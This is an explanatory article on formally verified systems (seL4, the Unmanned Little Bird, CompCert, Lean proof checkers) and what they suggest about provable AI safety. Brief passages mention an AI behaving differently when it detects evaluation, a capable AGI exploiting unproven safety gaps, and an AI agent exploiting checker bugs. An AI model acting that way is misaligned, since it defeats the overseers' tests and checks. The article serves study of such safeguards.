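# Formally verified software and cyber-physical systems: where provable AI safety is reachable now

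## What a formal guarantee is and why AI safety researchers study verified systems

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Over several decades, researchers and engineers have applied the method to chip designs, compilers, cryptographic code and the control software of trains and aircraft. The best-known success is the operating-system kernel seL4.

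For most of that time, proofs were too expensive for ordinary software. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. AI is changing this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

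Proofs of safety are available today for bounded software and machines, meaning systems whose inputs, actions and surroundings an engineer can write down in advance. Nobody has such a proof for a general AI system acting freely in the world. Some AI safety researchers hope to extend the method to general systems, and the bounded cases are their best evidence about how much work a proof takes and what can still go wrong even with one.

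### The form of the guarantee

No verified system is safe without qualification. Its guarantee is always a conditional, which in symbols looks like this:

$$M \wedge A \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x\; S(x, P(x))$$

A formal guarantee means that if the environment model $M$ is accurate and the assumptions $A$ hold, then the program $P$ behaves as the specification $S$ requires for every input $x$. The environment model describes mathematically whatever surrounds the system, which may be a processor, the laws of physics or people. For a small routine, the model may be just the rules of the programming language. A cyber-physical system is a physical machine controlled by software, such as a train or a power grid, so its environment model must also include some physics. If the model for a train assumes a certain grip between wheel and rail, and wet leaves reduce the grip below that level, the train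 may overrun its signal even though the proof is still valid.

Testers run a program on some of its possible inputs and check the results, which doesn't establish that the program works for every input. A routine that sorts ten 32-bit numbers has $2^{320}$ possible inputs, or roughly $10^{96}$, so even an enormous test campaign covers almost none of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before its release, only for users to find ways around its safety precautions within a day.

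Test results support statistical conclusions. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low, on the order of one per million miles. But the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to the cars. They also raise a concern specific to AI, that a system might behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated.

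A proof can fail for the first of these reasons too. If the environment model contains only polite drivers, the guarantee doesn't hold around aggressive ones. The advantage is that somebody had to write that assumption down, so a critic can find and dispute it.

### A sorting function, specified badly and then well

A program can be useless even when there is a valid proof that it meets its specification. For example, an obvious specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification for every input, because an empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order. This is easy to prove, but the program doesn't sort anything.

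Verification researchers would call this specification vacuous, meaning it is so weak that wrong or useless programs also satisfy it. To fix it, we can also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The empty-list program then fails on any non-empty input. Without the requirement about the number of times, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and pass. The second condition would not be enough alone either, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. For any list of numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output.

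A proof can then cover infinitely many lists in two steps. For example, a program might set aside the first item, sort the rest, and insert the item just before the first number at least as large, or at the end if there is none.

- On an empty list the program returns an empty list, which is in order and has the same items.
- Suppose the program works on every list of length $n$. Given a list of length $n+1$, it sorts the last $n$ items correctly, by supposition. Inserting the remaining item at the right place keeps the list in order and adds exactly that item. So the program works on every list of length $n+1$.

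Because the property holds in the empty case, it holds for length one, and therefore for length two, and so on for every length. This is mathematical induction, and proofs about large programs use it many times.

Even the repaired specification sets no limit on running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand names still satisfies it.

Mistakes are easier to notice in a specification that is too strong than in one that is too weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. Nobody will ever prove that statement, so its author will discover the error sooner or later. The first sorting specification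 is too weak, so its proof goes through at once and nothing alerts the author to the mistake.

A human expert can catch such errors by reading a short statement, but long statements are harder to check this way. Xena reports that one recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended.

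### What a proof checker does

A machine-checked proof is a proof written in a formal language and accepted by a small program called the proof checker. The checker has a fixed list of logical rules. For each step, it tests whether one of the rules permits that step given the earlier ones, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The most common systems for machine-checked proofs are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle.

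Finding a proof can be extremely hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a Metamath proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem at about 60,000 lines of Rocq, and a mathematician can rely on the theorem without reading them.

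The checker looks only at the steps of a proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. Kleppmann argues that this makes writing proofs an unusually good job for language models, because if the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The Lean Language Reference, however, puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious code. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem statement separately, in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the checker and confirms that it proves the user's statement.

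All of this depends on the checker being correct, and in 2026 the checker in Lean was found to have a serious bug. Kleppmann had written in December 2025 that getting an invalid proof past a checker was virtually impossible. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's checker accepted it. The bug was of the most serious kind because it allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the failure to a missing check in the program and found that the underlying logic was sound. A week-old version of an independent checker had accepted the same file because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

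Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers and verifying some of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean shipped with four checkers besides the official one. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but it assumes that standard set theory is consistent and does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the Lean community used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

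### The trusted base

The checker is part of the trusted base, verification engineers' term for everything that must be correct for the proof to be meaningful. The trusted base also includes the specification, the environment model, and any hardware or code that nobody has proved correct.

In practice the list gets long. The Ethereum Foundation publishes one for its verification of SP1, a virtual machine that runs programs for the RISC-V family of processors. The list includes the official description of RISC-V, the tools that translate both that description and the machine's own rules into Lean, and the theorem statements. Translation deserves particular suspicion when AI does it. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case in which a model rewrote a piece of software in Lean and found real bugs that way. They add that a proof about the rewritten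 version covers that version, and does not settle whether the original code is correct. (Their employer sells verification services, though the point hardly depends on that.)

Experience with HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code used in Firefox and Linux, suggests that the remaining errors are mostly in the parts that were not verified. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Karthikeyan Bhargavan, 2026) reviews the library's nine years of use. HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified source code and about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, and most of the bugs that users reported were in the connecting code. Twice the developers found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Bhargavan helped build the library and so is not neutral, but has little reason to overstate its flaws. The findings also fit the method, since verification does not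 remove errors from the trusted base.

### From verified code to guaranteed safe AI

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, with formal safety guarantees. They called this "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AGI may find that way and, if malicious, will use it.

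They want to build a hierarchy with proof-carrying code at the bottom. This idea, from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The next level is hardware that runs only such code. Secure devices would apply the same test to physical actions, so that a DNA synthesiser or a drone would not operate without a proof of safety. AI may write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker, and humans keep charge of the specifications. The proofs would then be trustworthy whatever the aims of the AI that produced them.

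Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under the plan will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. They call this part of the plan controversial. It would exclude most learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network rather than hand-written rules. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, which other AI tools would extract and rewrite as ordinary, provable code.

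A year later both men joined Dalrymple, Skalse and thirteen others in defining a broader family of approaches, guaranteed safe AI. It covers any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

- an environment model, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, describing how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, describing mathematically which effects are acceptable;
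- a verifier, which supplies a proof or another quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification, relative to the model.

This is the same conditional as in the sorting example, but with a much larger $M$. The sorting specification concerns only inputs and outputs. "No human comes to harm" concerns what happens after the output leaves the machine, so it cannot be stated without a model of the outside world. The definition therefore requires the model to include all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

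The 2024 framework is more permissive than its predecessor in some ways. The AI itself may be an opaque neural network, provided the verifier can establish that the system or its outputs meet the specification. The guarantee may also be a bound on the probability of failure instead of an outright proof. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but only about 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand.

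People are difficult to represent in any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate, so they suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the verifier to check the system against all of them. Specifications also become harder to write. Engineers already write them routinely for robots that must avoid collisions, but a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of the world, since whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything.

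The chatbot would need an open-world guarantee, which covers a system acting among people and events that nobody listed in advance. Researchers disagree about whether such guarantees are possible, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects statements from researchers who believe they are impossible.

The dispute matters for alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make capable AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail. Developers may specify something other than what they meant, as with the empty list, or they may specify the right thing but train a system that pursues something else. A proof that a system meets its specification would rule out the second failure wherever the specification and the environment model apply. It would not rule out the first, because the specification is part of the trusted base.

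## The seL4 operating-system kernel and the helicopter that ran it

Every program on a computer depends on the operating system's kernel, the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. The kernel controls which program runs next, which memory each program may use and which devices it may reach. It normally stops programs from reading each other's memory by setting up the processor's memory tables, but nothing restrains the kernel itself in the same way. An attacker who finds a kernel bug that lets them run their own code there can rewrite those tables, and then no program on the machine is safe, however carefully written. Even without an attacker, a kernel crash takes every program down with it.

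Most kernels are too large to be free of such bugs. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full privilege and moves everything else, including file systems, network software and device drivers, into ordinary programs. A bug in a driver then usually harms only the programs that rely on that driver. Small kernels still have bugs, and Heiser cites critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels. But a kernel of a few thousand lines is small enough to verify.

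seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines, developed in Sydney by a group that included Heiser. It provides threads, separate memory spaces, message passing, interrupt handling and little else. A program can use something only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token, stored by the kernel, that combines a reference to an object with a set of rights. For example, a program might hold a capability to send messages on one channel. It can't receive on that channel, and it can't use any channel for which it has no capability.

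### The three layers of the 2009 proof

In July 2009 the group completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code meets its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, believed it to be the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. They described the kernel in Isabelle at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, shows how these differ:

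- **The abstract specification** describes what each operation does but not how. Its scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else an idle thread that does nothing.
- **The executable specification** adds the algorithms. Its scheduler searches queues from the highest priority down, and threads of equal priority take turns. The group wrote this layer as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle.
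- **The C code** adds pointers, arrays and fixed-size machine words. Another tool reads it into Isabelle, using a formal model of the C language.

The proof shows that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that everything the lower layer can do is something the upper layer allows. To prove this, the group defined a relation $R$ that pairs each concrete state $s$ with the abstract states $\sigma$ it can represent. A queue of pointers in memory, for instance, represents a set of waiting threads. They then proved, for every kernel operation:

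$$\forall (\sigma, s) \in R,\;\; \forall s' \in C(s),\;\; \exists \sigma' \in A(\sigma):\;\; (\sigma', s') \in R$$

Here $C(s)$ is the set of states the concrete layer can reach from $s$ in one operation, and $A(\sigma)$ is the set the abstract layer allows from $\sigma$. If the C scheduler picks the ready thread with the highest priority, the step has a match because the abstract scheduler could have picked the same thread. If a bug made the C scheduler pick a blocked thread, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail. Once the starting states correspond, induction extends the match to every later state, as it extended the sorting proof to lists of every length. Because refinement is transitive, proving it for both pairs of neighbouring layers proves that the C code refines the abstract specification.

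The proof makes almost no assumptions about the programs running on the kernel. In the model, a program may make any change to the memory it can access and may call the kernel with any arguments. The theorem therefore covers even buggy and malicious programs. This is attractive for AI safety because the guarantee would still hold if the program were a neural network that nobody understands.

Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must be true before and after every operation. One invariant is that if object $x$ refers to object $y$, there is a way to get from $y$ back to $x$. This lets the kernel find and remove every reference to an object when deleting it. The group proved more than 150 invariants. They are laborious to prove because a change anywhere in the kernel could break any of them, so each proof must cover every operation.

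To keep the proof manageable, the developers simplified the kernel. It runs on one processor core and keeps interrupts off except at a few chosen points, where it checks whether any are waiting. Its C code avoids several common features, such as calls through function pointers. These simplifications did not make the kernel slow. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for sending a message, against 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code. However, the proof did not yet cover seL4's fastest route for sending messages.

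If the assumptions hold, the theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it are easier to find.

### What the proof cost

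Klein and colleagues published an unusually detailed breakdown of the effort.

| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated | 3 person-months, for the translator |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
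| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | part of the 200,000-line total | 9 person-years |

The prototype and C code together took 2.2 person-years, and the proof specific to seL4 took 11. Including the work on reusable tools, the proof took about 20 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel of this kind would take 6 person-years. They also compared their costs with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for a high level of conventional security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million, and the certification would not involve such a proof.

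Student projects that used the kernel, and work on adapting it to x86 processors, had revealed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a large share could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt hardware signalled "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but one line of the code checked for zero.

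Changing a verified kernel can take a lot of work. When the developers added a system call that bundled existing ones, the code took a day and the proof took less than a week. They later added a single-use capability for replying to messages, which changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof and took about a person-year to re-verify.

Heiser cites evidence that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If so, a kernel with a specification a thousand times larger would need a million times the effort. Splitting a system into separately verified modules reduces the effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too closely to split. This is a strong reason to verify a small kernel and let it isolate the larger, unverified programs, which is how most designers use seL4.

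### Later proofs: security and machine code

A kernel could meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification allowed one program to interfere with another. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, brings together the proofs that address this and other gaps.

Integrity means that a program can't change data unless the access policy allows it, whatever system calls the program makes. A companion theorem shows that no program can gain more authority than the policy gives it, so an engineer can check the policy once instead of checking the millions of states the system may pass through. Refinement preserves properties of this kind, so the group could prove them for the abstract specification and conclude that they also hold for the C code.

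Confidentiality means that a program can't learn anything about another without permission. If two runs differ only in data that program B isn't allowed to see, B must observe the same thing in both. Refinement alone doesn't guarantee this. The abstract scheduler can pick any ready thread, so a version that picked threads according to the bits of a secret key would be a valid refinement, and B could read the key from the order in which threads ran. As the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains, the theorem therefore applies between groups of threads that a special scheduler keeps apart, rather than between any two threads.

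The 2009 proof also relied on the C compiler, a program of hundreds of thousands of lines. The seL4 group built a tool to check the compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler itself. The tool proves that this particular machine code behaves as the C proof assumed, so the compiler may have bugs as long as none of them affected this output.

Which proofs apply depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two more recent results. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the machine-code proof for RISC-V, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in the second half of 2026.

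| Processor and mode | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, able to host virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| Arm, 64-bit, able to host virtual machines | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x86, 64-bit | yes | no | no | no |

Each "yes" applies to particular build settings on a particular chip. A developer who switches on multicore support gets a kernel without these proofs.

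### What the proofs assume

For seL4, the trusted base includes the following:

- **Hardware.** The processor must behave as its manual describes. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if it is faulty or if somebody tampers with it. One example is Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by reading neighbouring cells very rapidly.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines of C set up the kernel when the machine starts. The induction in the refinement proof needs a correct starting state, and the proof assumes that this code produces one.
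- **Assembly code.** Some 600 lines in the 2009 version handle tasks that C can't express, such as saving a thread's registers when another thread takes over.
- **Cache management.** The kernel must sometimes clear the processor's caches and its stored address translations. The developers test these operations but have not proved them correct.
- **Direct memory access.** Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor's memory tables, so a malicious driver could tell its device to overwrite the kernel. Some chips have an extra unit that restricts what devices can reach, but none of the verified configurations model it. The designer must either trust such drivers or configure that unit correctly without a proof.

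Two of these assumptions turned out to be false in July 2026. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) describes a critical cache-management bug on 32-bit Arm. A program with enough authority could crash the kernel by asking it to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still valid, but one of its premises was wrong. A separate bug, on 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, let one thread overwrite a value that another was about to read from a processor register, because the code that switches threads did not save that register. Both bugs affected verified configurations, and the first was in every earlier version.

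The code covered by the proof has a much better record. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every category of unverified code. The Foundation benefits from that claim, but it publishes the code, the proofs and its own critical bugs. Bhargavan's review of HACL* found the same pattern in cryptographic code.

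The specification can also differ from what users expect. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a gap between what a developer would expect from reading seL4's reference manual and what the group has proved. Anyone verifying a program that runs on seL4 will have to close that gap, because their proof needs an exact account of what each system call does.

### Timing channels and Spectre

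The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. Suppose program A uses a secret key and program B is designed to discover it. They share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. B fills the cache with its own data, waits while A runs, then measures how long its own reads take. A read is slow if A pushed that data out of the cache, so B can work out roughly which addresses A used. If those addresses depend on the key, B gets information about the key without reading any of A's memory.

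The theorem doesn't cover this because its environment model rests on an instruction-set description, which specifies the result of each instruction but deliberately leaves out how long it takes. In the model, B's reads return the same values whether they are fast or slow, so two runs with different keys look identical to B, although on a real chip B can tell them apart by timing its reads.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits the same gap in a more damaging way. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a check and continues executing before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it touched stays in the cache. An attacker can steer the guesses so that a victim program briefly reads a secret it should not, then recover the secret by timing. Meltdown, a related attack, lets a program read the kernel's memory. Neither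 attack contradicts any theorem about seL4, because the model does not include speculative execution.

seL4's developers first responded with patches. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists defences against both attacks for x86 processors from version 9.0.0. These are countermeasures to known attacks and come with no proof that other timing attacks will fail.

Since then, researchers in Sydney have been working on a general solution called time protection. The kernel clears or divides up all the hidden processor state that could carry information between programs, and makes each switch between them take a fixed time. It can do this only if the hardware lets it reset that state. Sison reports that the proof therefore relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which conventional instruction sets don't include. Even a complete proof will protect only machines whose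 chips meet that contract. At the September 2026 seL4 Summit, Sison described progress in extending the proof down to the C code without breaking the existing proofs, but the work is unfinished.

Spectre's part of this gap became obvious only after a physical discovery. Engineers had documented that the proofs excluded timing, so they knew where to look, but nobody could have listed Spectre itself as an exception in 2009. An environment model for an AI system acting in the world would have many more such omissions.

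### The Unmanned Little Bird

The best-known test of seL4 in a real machine involved the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA, the US military's research agency, broke into its software and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. The agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) then set out to secure it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes the work, most of which Boeing's engineers did.

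The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the aircraft, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. Originally the mission computer ran one large application on Linux, with nothing strong separating the camera software from the software that issued commands. The engineers changed this in stages:

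1. They moved the whole application, unaltered, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security but made the next stage possible.
2. They split it into separate virtual machines for the ground link and the camera-based navigation, with a third component for the network. The parts could communicate only through a few narrow channels.
3. They rewrote the communications, cryptography and mission-management software to run directly on seL4, using a programming language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, which they assumed an attacker could take over.
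4. They analysed the security of the whole system, given what each part could do if it were compromised.

A system like this has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in setting them up could open a path between components that should be separate. A tool called CAmkES generated the configuration from a diagram of the components, and a proof that it matched the diagram.

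In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while attackers targeted the mission computer through rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They had all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but could not break out of the virtual machine or affect the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

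A failed attack proves little about what a better-funded or more patient attacker could do. But the test was useful because it covered the many parts that had no proofs. The article acknowledges most of them. The argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter was informal. The generated proofs covered only one type of communication channel, and the proof about system start-up applied to a model of the start-up program, not its code. The analysis assumed that the cryptography was sound and did not consider radio jamming. At the time, the verified configurations that could host virtual machines had a proof of functional correctness but not of integrity or confidentiality.

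The theorems establish limits on which messages can reach the flight computer, but nobody proved anything about how the helicopter flies, including whether it stays stable or avoids hills. A fault in the control software could have crashed it without contradicting any theorem about seL4. Attackers who controlled the camera could also send false images to the mission software. That software checked the data it received, but nobody proved that the checks would catch every harmful input.

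The method works when the architecture alone enforces the desired property, as when the camera never needs to command the flight computer. According to the article, returns diminish when the property depends on the behavior of large, trusted components. An AI agent with permission to send emails and run code is such a component. seL4 could reliably confine it to those channels but could not distinguish a harmful email from a useful one.

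### seL4 in 2026

Since the helicopter flight, seL4 has been used more widely. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used the kernel in production electric cars since 2024. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include work on satellites and on a small throwable robot for police and soldiers, as well as a review of ten years of projects at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Adoption has still been slow, which Heiser attributes to how little the kernel provides: developers must supply their own drivers, file system and network software, and most successful projects have involved seL4's creators or people they trained.

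The proof has grown with the kernel, from 200,000 lines to well over a million. In 2026 the company Proofcraft, founded by leaders of the original verification, finished proving the functional correctness of a version for real-time systems on RISC-V. This version can limit how much processor time each task uses, so that a faulty task can't take the time a critical one needs. According to the July release notes, this work and the ongoing proof for Arm uncovered several of the bugs fixed in that release. Multicore verification is still in progress, which is a serious limitation because most processors have several cores.

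Verification also has to keep up with new hardware. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) listed five RISC-V platforms that ran seL4, only one of which had been verified by 2024. Klein is working to extend the proofs to many more under a DARPA programme.

AI has so far contributed more visibly to finding bugs in the unverified code. When the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 in the second half of 2026, after an audit of code outside the proofs, it thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. Anthropic (2026) says it uses Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and had disclosed 5,087 across 680 projects by early November. This kind of search complements proof well for a verified kernel, since it can concentrate on the boot code, the assembly code and the unverified configurations.

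Researchers also use seL4's proofs to test AI theorem provers, and the best systems can now prove most of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from those proofs. This doesn't show that AI could have done most of the original work, because the benchmark supplies theorem statements that people had already found to be true and useful. In 2009 the group had to discover which invariants the kernel needed, and often had to change the kernel when an invariant turned out to be false. Proofs of new software, where nobody has worked out the intermediate steps, are a better test of how far AI has reduced the cost of verification.

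## The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers also optimise the program to run faster, for instance by dropping calculations whose results are never used. A mistake by the compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without any warning, which compiler engineers call miscompilation. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a short function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. One version of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, translated it into code that returned "true".

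Testing can catch some compiler bugs because it runs the compiled program, but a proof about the source code cannot, since these bugs leave the source code correct. Makers of safety-critical software have traditionally switched off all optimisation, which makes the programs slower, and reviewed the compiler's output by hand, which is expensive.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it at INRIA, a French research institute, using the proof system now called Rocq. The proof covers every program that CompCert successfully compiles. The seL4 group instead checked a compiler's output for one particular program, and Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries cover the compiled code directly, so neither approach requires trusting a compiler.

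### The semantic preservation theorem

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the central property as follows, where $S$ is the source program, $C$ is the compiled program, and $S \Downarrow B$ means that $S$ can run with observable behaviour $B$:

$$S \text{ safe} \;\Rightarrow\; \forall B\; (C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B)$$

Semantic preservation means that if the source program has no undefined behaviour, every observable behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows. Observable behaviour includes all of the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, fails or runs forever. CompCert's *Context and motivations* notes that observable behaviour excludes running time and memory use, so the theorem can't rule out timing leaks like those described in the seL4 section.

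The restriction to "safe" programs excludes a lot of real software. The C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, such as writing past the end of an array, and a program that performs one has undefined behaviour. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the compiled code. CompCert doesn't repair a faulty C program, so somebody has to show separately that the source is free of such errors.

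The formula doesn't require $C$ to have all the behaviours of $S$, because the C standard often leaves choices to the compiler. For example, if an expression calls two functions that each print a word, the standard may allow either order, and the compiler has to pick one.

The theorem also applies only when CompCert produces code. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. This is the same weakness as in the sorting specification that accepts an empty list, but it does little harm here because users would immediately notice that their programs didn't compile.

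If a verification tool proves that every behaviour of the source program meets a specification, then every behaviour of the compiled program meets it too, provided that the tool and the compiler interpret C programs the same way. The risk that they don't is one reason seL4's developers don't rely on CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Heiser's explanation that the two projects use different logics and may make different assumptions about C.

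### How the proof works: register allocation

The version of CompCert that Leroy describes translates a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof of semantic preservation, and these proofs combine into one for the whole chain, as the proofs for seL4's layers do.

Register allocation is a good example of a pass. The program that enters it can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots inside it. The pass assigns each variable $r$ to a slot $\varphi(r)$, which is either a register or, if those run out, a place in memory. Variables can share a slot if the program never needs their values at the same time. Take this program:

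1. Read a number into $a$.
2. Read a number into $b$.
3. Set $c = a + b$.
4. Print $c$.

The program still uses both $a$ and $b$ after line 2, so they must go in different registers, say R1 and R2. It doesn't use $a$ after line 3, so $c$ can reuse R1.

To prove that this is correct for every program, Leroy uses a simulation argument. He defines a relation $\sim$ between states of the original program and states of the rewritten one, then proves that every step preserves it:

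$$s_1 \sim s_1' \;\wedge\; s_1 \xrightarrow{t} s_2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists s_2':\; s_1' \xrightarrow{t} s_2' \;\wedge\; s_2 \sim s_2'$$

Here $t$ is the input or output that the step performs, if any. If the two programs start in related states, then by induction they perform the same inputs and outputs throughout.

The hard part is choosing the relation. An obvious choice is that every variable has the same value as its slot, but this fails in the example. If the inputs are 3 and 4, then after line 3 the original program still has $a = 3$, while R1 contains 7. Leroy's relation considers only live variables, meaning those whose current values the program may still use:

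$$R(r) = R'(\varphi(r)) \quad \text{for every variable } r \text{ that is live at this point}$$

$R$ gives the values of the variables and $R'$ the contents of the slots. After line 3 only $c$ is live, and R1 contains 7 as required. If the compiler had put both $a$ and $b$ in R1, line 2 would have overwritten the 3 while $a$ was still live, and the relation would no longer hold.

This argument goes in the opposite direction from seL4's refinement proof, which matched every step of the lower layer with one in the layer above. Here every source step has a match in the compiled program, which is easier to prove. This is enough because the languages in this version are deterministic, so the compiled program can behave in only one way given the same inputs, and the proof has already matched that behaviour to the source.

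Finding a good assignment of variables to registers is a hard search problem. Leroy used unverified code to propose an assignment and a small verified function to check that no two conflicting variables share a slot. If the check fails, compilation stops. An untrusted program can therefore do the search without weakening the correctness theorem, just as an untrusted AI can write a proof for a checker to inspect.

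The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which 76% were proofs. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower on average than those from GCC at optimisation level 2.

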